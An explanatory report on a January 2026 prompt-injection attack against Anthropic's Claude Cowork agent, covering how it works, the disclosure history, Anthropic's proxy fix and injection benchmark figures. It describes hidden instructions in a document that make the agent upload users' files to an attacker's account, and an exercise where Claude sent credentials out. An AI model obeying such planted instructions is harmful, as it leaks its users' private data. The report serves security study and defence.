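# The file-exfiltration attack on Anthropic's Claude Cowork, January 2026

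## What is Cowork, and how can a document give it orders?

Claude Cowork is an AI agent for general office work. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands and change files as well as answer questions. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude language models, released Cowork as a research preview on 12 January 2026. Two days later, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that a document with hidden instructions could make the agent upload a user's files to somebody else's Anthropic account. Security researchers call this kind of unauthorised transfer exfiltration.

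At launch, Cowork was a tab in Claude's macOS desktop app, next to the Chat and Code tabs. Only subscribers to the Max plan, at $100 or $200 a month, could use it. Anthropic opened it to the $20 Pro plan on 16 January, to business customers a week later, and to Windows users on 10 February. Cowork was built on Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, which people mostly run by typing into a terminal. According to the launch post, Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), developers had started using Claude Code for almost everything besides code, and the company wanted a version for people who do not program. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* that the team reportedly built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with Claude Code. Anthropic suggested using Cowork for clerical tasks such as renaming everything in a downloads folder or turning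 screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses.

### An ordinary task

The programmer Simon Willison tried Cowork on launch day. He attached his folder of unfinished blog posts and asked which recent ones he had not yet published and which were closest to ready (Willison, 2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*).

Cowork first ran a command that listed the 46 text, Markdown and web-page files in the folder that had changed in the last 90 days. It began reading them to learn what each was about, ran 44 web searches restricted to Willison's site to see which had already appeared there, and returned a ranked list. First on the list was a 22,602-byte piece that Cowork judged to need only a final read. Willison thought the answer was good, although one of the suggestions had already been published in the documentation for one of his software projects, and he had never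 intended it for the blog.

Willison wrote one sentence, and the model wrote the commands. The model runs on Anthropic's servers and can only take in and produce text. A second program, the agent loop, sends it the conversation so far. The model replies with a command, and the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation, and sends the conversation back to the model for the next step. So when Cowork reads a draft, the draft's text goes into the model's input, in the same conversation as the user's request.

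### A computer inside the computer

Software that writes and runs its own commands can do a lot of damage on somebody's laptop. Claude Code initially handled this by asking the user's permission before doing anything risky, which is reasonable when the user is a programmer. Anthropic did not think this would work for Cowork. Its later engineering post, *How we contain Claude across products*, argues that nobody should expect an office worker to judge shell code, so the limits on what Cowork can do have to work without the user's help.

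Cowork therefore ran its code in a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer walled off from the real one, with its own Linux operating system and disk. The VM also had a practical purpose. Felix, who works on Cowork at Anthropic, explained in a March 2026 forum comment that Claude solves many problems by first writing a small program, and that the company wanted it to do this on a computer other than the user's.

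From inside the VM, the agent could see the workspace folder the user had chosen to share and a folder of Claude's settings, but not the rest of the user's disk. The user's passwords and other credentials stayed in the real computer's keychain. Willison noticed the arrangement because his drafts turned up under an odd path beginning with "/sessions/zealous-bold-ramanujan". He then asked Cowork to describe its surroundings and posted the answer on GitHub (simonw, 2026, *Linux Container Environment Report*). It lists an Ubuntu system with four processor cores, just under 4 GB of memory, no administrator rights, and proxies that carry all network traffic. A model's description of the machine it runs on is not great evidence, and a commenter pointed out that the diagram seems to have two of the layers the wrong way round. But an outside inspection of the disk image, *A Review of Claude Cowork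 Virtualization*, found much the same thing, and Anthropic's engineering post agrees on the main points.

A filter also limited code in the VM to contacting internet domains on an allowlist. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026), a short note that shares its title with PromptArmor's article, describes the list as a protection against attacks that trick the agent into sending users' data away. The inspection of the disk image, which dates from early 2026, found 22 domains on the list, including the public collections from which programmers download JavaScript, Python and Rust components, Ubuntu's update servers, and Anthropic's own API.

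An API, or application programming interface, lets programs use a service, much as a website or app lets people use it. The first version of Cowork could not work unless the filter allowed the domain of Anthropic's API. The agent loop ran inside the VM while the model ran on Anthropic's servers, so every step of every task required a call from one to the other.

Besides conversations with the model, the domain also carries the Files API, which lets a program upload a file to Anthropic's storage and get back an identifier for use in later requests. Each request must include an API key, a secret string that authenticates the account behind the request, according to Anthropic's developer reference. An uploaded file goes to the account whose key the program used. Anthropic's documentation warns that everyone who shares the same section of that account can access the file, which does not belong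 to a particular conversation.

The allowlist applied to code in the VM, but the agent also has other contact with the outside world. Anthropic's current help page, *Use Claude Cowork safely*, says that network restrictions do not cover the web search tool or the software behind many connectors, which let the agent use other services such as email or a database. The page describes a product that has changed since January 2026. Cowork sessions now run in temporary environments on Anthropic's servers and reach the user's folders through the desktop app.

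### One stream of text

Suppose a user asks Cowork to summarise the minutes of a society's meeting, and the secretary has typed in them, "All summaries of these minutes must rhyme." A human assistant would see that the line came from the secretary and not from the boss, and would write ordinary prose or at least ask. The model receives the user's request and the minutes as one run of text, with instructions about the summary in both, so there is a fair chance that it will write the summary in rhyme.

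This is a harmless case of indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads instructions in content it is using for a task and follows them as if they came from the user. It is called "indirect" because the person who writes the instructions doesn't need access to the system, only to write something the system will later read. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre: a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate.

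Older kinds of software, such as databases, can prevent this sort of mix-up by receiving commands and data separately, so that nothing a stranger types into a web form will run as a command. Language models have no equivalent. They break all their input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. According to David C, there is no "data" or "instruction" at that level. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) traces the problem to the first step of the computation. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the word "must" becomes the same list whether the user or the allotment secretary typed it.

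Developers put markers around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the user or from a tool's output, such as a web page the agent has opened. They then train models to follow instructions from the user and treat tool output only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell tested how well the markers work in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). They trained small classifiers to read, from a model's internal activity, which source the model was treating a piece of text as coming from. Then they wrapped messages written by real users in the markers for tool output. If the markers had worked, the signal for "user" should have dropped to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88% across four models. How the text sounded affected the signal more than its label did. None of the four was a Claude model, and all were of moderate size, so the exact figures may not carry over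 to the models in Cowork. The missing boundary is a more general problem, though. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (October 2026) still describes agents as having no hard separation between instructions and data.

That paper also distinguishes between an injection being present and an injection working. Models often ignore planted instructions, and companies train them to. The same document may fail to steer the agent on one run and succeed on the next.

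Forbidding the model to follow any instruction it finds in a file would block requests that users often make, such as "Fill in this form according to the notes at the top." Cowork even has a type of file for this purpose, the Skill, a set of written instructions that teaches Claude how to do a kind of task. Anthropic supplied some with the product, including ones for making documents and presentations, and users share others. Most are plain Markdown text, and PromptArmor observes that people tend not to read them very closely.

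### The lethal trifecta

An injection that only makes a summary rhyme is harmless, but others can do real harm, depending on what else the agent can do. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", proposed a test for this seven months before Cowork came out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker who can get text in front of an agent with all three can tell it to fetch the private data and send it to them. This kind of theft fails if any one is missing, because the agent then has no private data to steal, never reads the attacker's text, or cannot send the data out.

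Cowork had the first ability because it was designed to work on the user's own files. Anthropic's launch examples involved expense records and working notes, which are private in most offices.

Cowork had the second as soon as the user gave it anything written by someone else, such as a client's report, a web page, an email received through a connector, or a Skill from an online forum. Willison's test run was unusually safe in this respect because he had pointed Cowork at his own drafts and website.

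The allowlist was meant to restrict the third. It blocked code in the VM from nearly all of the internet, including any server an attacker might set up to receive data. But the code could still reach the listed domains, and PromptArmor's demonstration used one of them. Users who added connectors or paired Cowork with Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, gave the agent more ways to act outside the VM. Willison thinks that, in general, there are almost limitless ways to send data out, since any tool that can make a web request can include data in it.

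### What Anthropic told users

In its launch post for Cowork, Anthropic told users that Claude could not read or edit anything without explicit access and would ask before taking any significant action. It also warned that Claude could do destructive things, such as deleting local files, if instructed to, and that users should be very clear about such matters because Claude might misread an instruction. Another risk was prompt injection, which Anthropic described as attempts to alter Claude's plans through content from the internet. The company said it had built "sophisticated defenses", but that securing what agents do in the real world was "still an active area of development in the industry". It said the risks were not new with Cowork, though Cowork might be the first tool many users had tried that went beyond a simple conversation. It recommended precautions and referred readers to its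 help pages.

The help page, as Willison quoted it on launch day, advised users to avoid giving Cowork access to files with sensitive information, "like financial documents". It also advised them to limit the browser extension to sites they trusted and to be equally careful about adding sites to the default internet access. Its advice to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection" soon drew objections.

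A fuller version of the page survives from 10 February 2026. Anthropic suggested setting up a separate folder for Claude and keeping backups. It said users did not need to check each command but should watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they had not mentioned or a task growing beyond what they had asked for, and stop the task if something seemed off. Anthropic also said that it trained Claude to recognise and refuse malicious instructions, and that it scanned untrusted content for likely injections before that content could affect the model. Even so, it described the chances of an attack as "still non-zero" and told users that they remained responsible for everything Claude did on their behalf, including any data it accessed or modified.

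## How did the attack get files out of a sealed environment?

PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on a routine office task, in which a user wants Cowork to analyse a folder of confidential property papers, including appraisals and loan estimates. The firm played both the user and the attacker. The attack took five steps, and nearly every step had some protection that might have stopped it.

### From the folder to the attacker's account

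The user first connects the folder to Cowork. Anthropic had advised people to keep sensitive files away from the agent, and anyone who followed that advice would have been safe, but a user who wants loan estimates analysed has to share them. PromptArmor also complained that Anthropic gave this advice while encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops. Sharing only one folder limited the possible loss.

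Next, the user uploaded a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. It posed as a Skill for property work and looked like an ordinary Markdown Skill that somebody had edited and saved in Word, so few people would have found the format strange. The document also contained a passage that the attacker had formatted so that even a careful human reader would not notice it. Cowork works from the text stored in the file, so it read the passage anyway.

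The user then asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the new Skill. Cowork opens the document using its own Skill for reading Word files, and the hidden passage is added to the conversation alongside the user's request. The protection at this point was the model's training to ignore instructions that appear in content, and it failed. Disguising the document as a Skill may have helped, since the user had asked Cowork to follow it. PromptArmor maintains that the attack does not depend on this disguise, and that an ordinary document, a web page or a connector could deliver the instructions just as well.

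Following the hidden passage, the agent runs a command that uploads the largest file it can find to the Files API, using the attacker's API key, which was also in the passage. Anthropic had told users in its launch post that Claude would ask before taking any significant action, but PromptArmor found that the process required no human approval. A user watching the screen could have expanded a line reading "Running command" and seen the full request, but they would have needed to understand shell code, and the address in it belonged to Anthropic. The VM did not protect the file because it was in the folder the user had shared, and the network filter let the request through.

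Finally, the attacker opens their own Anthropic account and finds the file there. In the demonstration, it was a loan estimate, the form on which an American lender sets out the terms of a proposed mortgage. It contained financial figures and personal details, including partial Social Security numbers. Anthropic's developer documentation says that users cannot download files they upload through the Files API, but this does little to stop the attacker, who can read the file by asking Claude about it. The file stays in storage until someone deletes it, and the victim cannot do so because they have no access to the attacker's account.

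An attacker could have taken much larger files. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the same route in Claude's chat product in October 2025. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, he cited a limit of 30 MB per file and noted that an attacker could upload several files. Anthropic's developer documentation gives a limit of 500 MB per file. PromptArmor also found that when Claude tried to read a text file with a PDF extension, it returned API errors for the rest of the conversation.

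### What the user had to do

The attack required the user to connect a folder, upload the Word document and ask Cowork to use it. Some later accounts make it sound more automatic. *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* (Borah, 2026) says the document needed "no interaction beyond opening the file", but opening it in Word would not have exposed any files, because Word does not act on instructions in a document's text. The hidden instructions specified the largest file, which happened to be a financial document. Borah incorrectly writes that they told Cowork to find financial documents.

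Accounts also differ on how the document reached the agent. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* (2026), the attacker gets it into the connected folder. Anthropic describes a malicious file placed in the workspace but doesn't specify who put it there. In PromptArmor's own account, the user uploads it. This affects how easy the attack would be in practice, because the attacker needs no access to the user's computer but must persuade the user to take a file and use it.

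A user could easily take all three actions, because Cowork is designed for them and none looks risky to someone who thinks they have found a useful template. After the third, the attack required no further action from the user.

### Two requests to the same address

Suppose Cowork uploads two files, the first with the credential for the user's own session and the second with the attacker's API key. Both requests leave from the same VM, go to the same Anthropic domain and use the same file-upload function.

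The filter checks each request's destination and lets both requests out because they are going to the same allowlisted address. Anthropic's server then checks the credentials. Both are valid, so it stores the first file in the user's account and the second in the attacker's.

Each check worked as its designers intended, but nothing in the system connected where a request came from with whose account it was for. The filter could verify that a request came from the user's VM, but it did not check the account. The server could identify the account but could not detect that the request came from somebody else's VM. Anthropic explains that requests from Cowork reach the server looking like requests from any other program.

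A shop could make the same mistake by ruling that the day's takings may leave the building only to go to the bank. A dishonest employee could follow that rule and still pay the money into his own account. To catch him, somebody would also have to check the account number on the paying-in slip.

Anthropic later concluded that it had misunderstood what an allowlist does. The company had thought of the list as a set of destinations that Claude could safely contact. It now suggests thinking of each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that permission to contact a domain is permission to use every function available there. By listing its own API, Anthropic had also allowed code in the VM to upload files to any Anthropic account for which it had a key.

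The same reasoning applies to the other domains on the list. An administrator may allow a site so that programmers can download components from it, but if people can also publish there, the entry allows publishing too. In October 2025 Rehberger thought it quite possible that other domains on the chat product's list would permit similar attacks (Embrace The Red). To judge whether an allowlist is safe, somebody has to check whether any function of each listed service would let a stranger receive data. Checking that a reputable company owns the domain is not enough, since the Cowork attack sent files through Anthropic's own domain.

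### The confused deputy

Computer scientists called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated code into a form the machine could run, kept statistics on which language features people used. It stored them in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also tell the compiler where to save its debugging output.

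One user gave the compiler the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, as the place to save its debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, but not whether the user did. The compiler had permission, so its output overwrote the billing records, even though the user wasn't allowed to change them.

Hardy blamed the compiler's two sources of authority. Tymshare had given it permission for the statistics, and the user gave it permission for the user's own files. When the compiler asked to open a file, it could not indicate which permission it was relying on. It was acting as a deputy for both, and the user could get it to use Tymshare's permission.

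Cowork was in a similar position. It could read the folder because the user had shared it, and it could send requests out of the VM because Anthropic had listed the domain. The attacker could do neither but could supply text, much as Tymshare's user supplied a file name, and the agent used its own permissions to follow the instructions in that text. The filter made the same error as Tymshare's operating system by checking what the program could do but not whose instructions it was following.

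The comparison is imperfect because the compiler took orders from its user, while Cowork took them from a stranger who had written a document. A compiler also has a fixed set of inputs, and its programmers know which are file names, whereas a language model may treat any sentence it reads as a request. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy".

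Hardy did not think Tymshare could solve the problem by having the compiler refuse to write to the billing file, because the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more later. Tymshare tried letting the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using, but soon had programs that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to replace file names with what he called capabilities. A capability identifies a particular file and carries permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. A user without permission to change the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not give the compiler one.

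A capability in this sense is much narrower than the one Anthropic accidentally granted. Cowork's agent would have permission to use its own user's account, rather than permission to contact a domain where millions of people have accounts. Rehberger had recommended a similar restriction in his October 2025 report, and Anthropic's eventual fix worked on the same principle.

### How strong is the evidence?

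PromptArmor ran the property demonstration against Claude Haiku, which The Decoder describes as Anthropic's weakest model. The firm reported that the attack also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In that test, a user developing an AI tool uploaded a malicious integration guide, a document that explains how to connect one piece of software to another. Opus 4.5 then sent customer records to the attacker's account through the same upload function.

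PromptArmor describes the second test in one sentence and a screenshot, because it was writing mainly for everyday users and preferred to explain the example that involved an everyday user. The two tests used different models, documents and tasks. They show that both models could fall for this kind of attack, but not how much harder Opus was to fool or whether the fake property Skill would have worked on it.

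PromptArmor also doesn't report how many attempts it made or how often the attack succeeded in either test. One success could come from an attack that works nine times in ten, or from one that works once in two hundred if the researchers tried many times. The Decoder concluded that Opus 4.5 "remains highly vulnerable", but this test can't support a conclusion that strong.

The firm also has a commercial interest. It sells a service that monitors AI products for risks like this one, and its article ends with an advertisement for that service. I would expect such a company to choose a vivid example and leave out the runs that failed, but that is very different from inventing the result.

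Anthropic later confirmed the route, though it had an interest in playing the attack down. Its account credits a "third-party disclosure" without naming PromptArmor, but the details match: hidden instructions in a file, an attacker's key, an upload through the Files API, and a filter that allowed the request because it went to an approved domain.

It remains uncertain how often a model would follow the instructions in the hidden passage, but the filter would have let the upload command through every time the agent issued it.

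### Were there any victims?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone using this route to steal a real user's files. Neither Anthropic's account nor PromptArmor's mentions any victims. The most similar cases all differ from this attack in some important way.

OX Security's *Malware-Slop* (2026) describes a real malicious package on npm, the public collection of JavaScript components. The package copied files from a folder that Claude uses for uploads and outputs (The Hacker News, 2026). It then sent them to the attacker's repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, using the attacker's own GitHub credential, which was included in the package. The Cowork attack also sent files to a reputable service with the attacker's credential. But the npm package was an ordinary malicious program that stole the files itself, and it did not use the Files API.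 OX Security saw about seven uploads and thinks most were the attacker's own tests.

In October 2026, researchers at Forever Security found planted instructions in a file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The firm's *Markdown Is the New Executable* identifies the target as Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The firm says it stopped the attack before any code ran.

In a laboratory, researchers at the security company Darktrace used the Files API to move a 1 GB file off a machine. The technique required an attacker to have already broken into a developer's computer and obtained an API key. Application Security Standards' *Protect AI API Keys Like Production Credentials to Prevent Breach* (2026) calls it a demonstration and "not a confirmed breach in the wild".

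The absence of reports is only weak evidence that nobody tried the attack on Cowork. The original file stays in place, and the copy goes to an account the user cannot see. Anthropic also warns that after an injection makes an agent send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised API call. But a thief would have had to keep the stolen files in an account on Anthropic's servers, and the malicious document contained that account's key. Anybody who found the document could have given the key to Anthropic, which might have deterred some thieves.

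## What did Anthropic know, and what did it do?

Eleven weeks before Anthropic released Cowork, Johann Rehberger told the company that an attacker could use its Files API to steal data. He had found the vulnerability in claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, which can also run code. Anthropic first rejected the report and later accepted it, but released Cowork with the same vulnerability.

### The October report

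When a question calls for it, claude.ai writes a small program and runs it on Anthropic's servers. Shortly before Rehberger's report, Anthropic had started letting these programs contact the internet. It called the default setting "Package managers only", after the tools that download ready-made software components. Rehberger read the list of domains this setting allowed and noticed that the first was Anthropic's own API.

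In Rehberger's demonstration on Embrace The Red, a user asks Claude to summarise a document from an attacker. Hidden instructions in the document make Claude retrieve the user's last conversation with a new feature for searching past chats, save it as a file, and upload it to the attacker's account with the attacker's API key. This worked on Rehberger's first try. Claude then refused the instructions for quite a while, apparently because there was a readable API key in the middle of the document. Rehberger eventually found a version that worked, and kept the exact text to himself.

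Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform companies use to receive reports from outside researchers. Anthropic closed the report an hour later, replying that the issue was a matter of model safety and therefore explicitly out of scope under its policy. Rehberger considered it a security vulnerability in the default network settings. He wrote that safety protects people from accidents, while security protects them from adversaries.

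The two labels imply different fixes. If the problem is that Claude followed instructions in a document, Anthropic has to train it not to, and nobody knows how to make such training fully reliable. If the problem is that the network settings let a stranger's key through, engineers can change the settings without retraining Claude.

After Rehberger published his findings, Anthropic told him on 30 October that reports of this kind were in scope after all. It blamed the closure of his report on a process error. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* also places the reversal after publication. Rehberger's account mentions no promise to fix the flaw, and SecurityWeek emailed Anthropic to ask whether it planned to.

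Several news reports, including Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), place this first discovery in Claude Code. Rehberger's post is about claude.ai. The mistake may come from his name for the part he tested, "Claude's Code Interpreter". The difference matters because claude.ai, unlike Claude Code, has no access to the user's disk.

In October, an attacker could target anything Claude could access in a chat, such as past conversations, uploaded documents and data from connected services. Cowork made the flaw more serious because an attacker could use the same upload to take files from a folder on a user's computer.

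### Why PromptArmor went public

PromptArmor published its demonstration on 14 January, two days after Cowork launched. The firm said it was alerting users because Anthropic had acknowledged the risk but left them to deal with it. It hoped they would get better at recognising the "suspicious actions" Anthropic had warned them to look out for. This reason is slightly odd, since PromptArmor argues in the same article that ordinary users shouldn't be expected to recognise such actions.

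Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the company privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. PromptArmor's article did not say whether it had contacted Anthropic first. If it had, Anthropic got at most two days' notice about Cowork. The case for waiting was also weaker than usual, because Rehberger's description of the route had been public since October. Its readers could have guessed that the route might work in the new product. PromptArmor confirmed that it did while the route was still open, which was useful to attackers as well as users.

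Anthropic's first response is known only secondhand. On 16 January, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed plans to update the Cowork VM, but did not quote anyone from Anthropic. The article's opening summary describes Anthropic as already "deploying" the updates.

According to Apostol, the update would reduce Cowork's access to sensitive files and improve how the VM dealt with the API. Only the second change would have closed the exfiltration route, because Cowork has to read the shared folder to do its job.

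On the same day, Anthropic opened Cowork to subscribers on its $20 plan. If Apostol's main text is right and the update was still being planned, the company was giving more people access to a product with a publicly disclosed flaw.

### The token check

Anthropic described the fix on 25 May 2026 in its engineering post on how it contains Claude. It had added a proxy inside the VM, a program that intercepts every request to Anthropic's API and either forwards or blocks it.

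Requests to the API are encrypted, so a filter that only relays them can see which domain they are going to but can't read the API key inside. Anthropic therefore used a man-in-the-middle proxy, a technique that attackers also use to spy on other people's traffic. The proxy receives each request as if it were the destination, decrypts and inspects it, then sends it on over a second encrypted connection.

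The proxy allows only requests that carry the VM's own session token, a temporary credential that Cowork issues to one VM for one session. If someone repeated PromptArmor's attack against the repaired version, the agent might still follow the hidden passage and issue the upload command, but the proxy would block the request because it contains the attacker's key. If the command used the VM's token instead, the upload would go through, but the file would end up in the user's own account, where the attacker could not open it.

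The proxy also blocks certain headers, the lines of technical information at the top of a request, that code in the VM could have used to make Anthropic's server fetch something from another address. The server is outside the VM and not subject to its allowlist, so an attacker could presumably have bypassed both this way.

The check works better in the VM than on Anthropic's server, because the server cannot identify which requests come from Cowork. The attacker's key is valid for ordinary use, such as uploading the attacker's own files from their own computer, so the server would accept it. Checking the internet address wouldn't help much, because one employee in an office might be using Cowork while another runs ordinary software with a different account's key. Inside the VM, the source is certain because every request that reaches the proxy has come from this user's session.

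The proxy runs in the same virtual machine (VM) as the commands it is supposed to check, so it works only as long as those commands cannot tamper with it. Anthropic says that Cowork's VM has six main isolation mechanisms, two of which would survive if the agent gained full control of the system inside. It does not say whether the proxy would survive.

Rehberger had proposed much the same fix in October. He suggested that the sandbox, the walled-off environment where Claude runs code, should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Anthropic's version is a little stricter. If a programmer left a key to their own account in the shared folder, Rehberger's rule would let code in the VM use it because it belongs to the right account, but Anthropic's proxy would reject it because it is not the session token. Either rule would have stopped PromptArmor's upload. Anthropic had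 the basic idea in writing 79 days before it released Cowork, though nobody outside the company knows how much work the proxy took to build.

### How Anthropic tells the story

Anthropic lists the flaw under the heading "Risk we missed". The third party it credits but does not name was probably PromptArmor, because the attack works the same way as the one PromptArmor described. Willison also made the connection on 30 May, when he wrote that the post covered the Files API route he had written about before, in a note on PromptArmor's article. Someone else could also have reported the flaw to Anthropic privately.

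The post leaves out Rehberger's October report, which described the route to Anthropic and suggested a fix. "Missed" is therefore a generous word, though it may accurately describe what happened inside the company. The people who handled reports about claude.ai may never have spoken to the people building Cowork, and Anthropic has not said whether they did. If they didn't, the company missed the risk in Cowork because it failed to pass on what it already knew.

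Anthropic also writes that the model could not have helped, because there was "nothing anomalous for it to catch". Rehberger's experience suggests otherwise. Claude repeatedly refused his instructions, apparently because of the attacker's API key, and a document containing its own API key and a request for the user's files is fairly anomalous. He eventually got past these refusals, so Anthropic is still right that it needed a barrier that did not depend on the model's judgment.

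Anthropic is otherwise frank in the post. It calls this its "most consequential incident" and traces it to the failure of an allowlist proxy that it had built itself. The standard parts of its products' isolation, which other engineers had tested for years, held up.

### When did the repair arrive, and did claude.ai get it?

The post does not date the repair, and Anthropic's *Release notes* do not mention it. Anthropic must have made it between mid-January and 25 May. During that time, the company added features to Cowork that let users schedule recurring tasks (25 February), direct the agent from their phones (17 March), and have it operate the programs on their screens (23 March). On 9 April it dropped the "research preview" label and made Cowork generally available. The public record does not show whether Anthropic had closed the route by then.

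Less is known about claude.ai, where Rehberger had first found the problem. In March 2026, the security firm Oasis Security described a chain of three flaws in the chat product. Its *Claude.ai Prompt Injection to Data Exfiltration* lists the Files API route as one of them. According to TechRadar, code in claude.ai could still connect to Anthropic's API, and an attacker could still supply a key and have Claude upload a file of sensitive information from the victim's past conversations. The OECD's *Claude AI Vulnerabilities Enable Silent Data Theft and Malicious Redirects* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is dated 18 March, almost five months after Rehberger's report.

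Oasis Security told Anthropic about the flaws before publishing *Claudy Day*. *Claudy Day* reports that Anthropic had fixed the flaw that let the instructions in and was still working on the other two, including the upload route. Anthropic's May post describes the token check only for Cowork. The company may well have closed the route in claude.ai since then, but it does not appear to have announced a fix.

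Users of claude.ai could protect themselves by switching off network access for code, which Anthropic says keeps data from leaving the sandbox even if something goes wrong. The first version of Cowork could not offer this protection because it needed the API for every step.

### Should users have been expected to notice?

Anthropic advised users to monitor Claude for signs of prompt injection. Willison objected on launch day, two days before anyone had demonstrated the attack, because he did not think it was fair to ask this of people who do not program. PromptArmor quoted him and agreed. Margaret Cunningham of Darktrace told Apostol that people who understand the technology are protected because they know how to isolate an agent and which connectors to avoid, while the people Cowork was made for are left exposed.

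Anthropic's figures suggest that expertise doesn't help as much as Cunningham implies. Users of Claude Code, who are mostly developers, approved about 93% of its permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention the more requests they saw. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless. But if programmers stop reading the commands they approve, an office worker is unlikely to catch a bad one in a panel they have to click to open.

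Anthropic released Cowork as a preview, at first only to people paying at least $100 a month, and told them plainly that an attack might succeed. Willison gave the company credit for this and called its warnings honest, because no developer can guarantee that nobody will find a way past its defences. He also admitted that he often ran Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, and thought that people would not take prompt injection seriously until it caused a high-profile incident.

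Anthropic's warnings didn't distinguish between two problems. Anthropic was right that the whole industry was still working on how to stop a model from following hidden instructions, and it could reasonably ask early users to accept some of that risk. But the filter that accepted a stranger's key was an ordinary engineering problem in Anthropic's own product. Rehberger had suggested a solution, and the company later built a very similar one. The launch post gave users no reason to think that this part of the risk was fixable.

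By May, Anthropic's position had moved close to that of its critics. It wrote that how strongly an agent is isolated should depend on how well its users can judge what it is about to do. If the typical user lacks the expertise to approve an exception, the boundary should be "absolute and always-on". In a table comparing its products, Anthropic marked reliance on the user as not applicable to Cowork. This is hard to reconcile with the February help page, which told users to watch for unexpected behaviour and held them responsible for everything Claude did.

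### Was Cowork built too fast?

The flaw was older than Cowork, so the rush to build the product cannot have created it. Rehberger found it in claude.ai in October. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had boasted of building Cowork in a week and a half, and asked whether security had received enough attention in that time. But the flaw doesn't look like a slip in code that Claude wrote too quickly either, because the mistake was in choosing what to allow.

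More time might not have helped either. Anthropic had eleven weeks between Rehberger's report and the launch of Cowork, and the route still worked in claude.ai when Oasis Security tested it. Anthropic says its security review before claude.ai launched concentrated on the parts it had built itself, because those are usually the weakest. That review may have come too early to cover the allowlist, since Anthropic added network access later.

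The criticism is stronger when applied to the decision to launch. Cowork exposed people's own files to an existing flaw, and somebody preparing the release could have checked which open reports on Anthropic's other products would now matter more. A team with ten days to build a product is less likely to do that than a team with three months. It is not public whether anyone at Anthropic did so and decided to launch anyway.

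## Why is an agent that handles local files hard to secure?

The token check was a fairly clean fix, because almost no legitimate task in Cowork requires somebody else's API key. Most of what an attacker wants from an agent is harder to forbid, because users also want the agent to read other people's documents, open private files and send data to other services. Most defences against attackers therefore hinder users too.

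### Training and classifiers

Anthropic trains Claude to ignore planted instructions. It also runs classifiers, models that scan incoming text for injections or check the agent's actions before they happen. Developers publish test results for such defences in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a model. Many of the tests come from the security firm Gray Swan.

The figures below cover five versions of Claude Opus, starting with the one available when Cowork launched. The Opus 4.7 figures come from Anthropic, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the rest from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

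| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer's screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan, Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% on one attempt, 5–6% after 100 |
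| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect prompt injection | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Using a web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The tests differ, so Opus 4.8 is not necessarily worse than Opus 4.7. The models have clearly improved. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, from a more capable line of Claude models, had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September system card, notes a further improvement.

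At a success rate of 0.1%, about 100 attacks would succeed if agents read 100,000 poisoned documents once each, assuming the benchmark rate carried over to real documents. The real rate could be lower, because many people who poison documents are probably worse at it than Gray Swan's testers, or higher, because an attacker can try different wordings in private and distribute only the one that works.

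The Opus 4.5 figures suggest that some attacks are much more effective than others, or some targets much weaker. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but the measured figure was 63%. The average success rate is therefore a poor guide to how one particular document will fare.

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher running an internal security exercise emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Defences against injection rely heavily on what the user seems to want, and here the user had entered the instruction.

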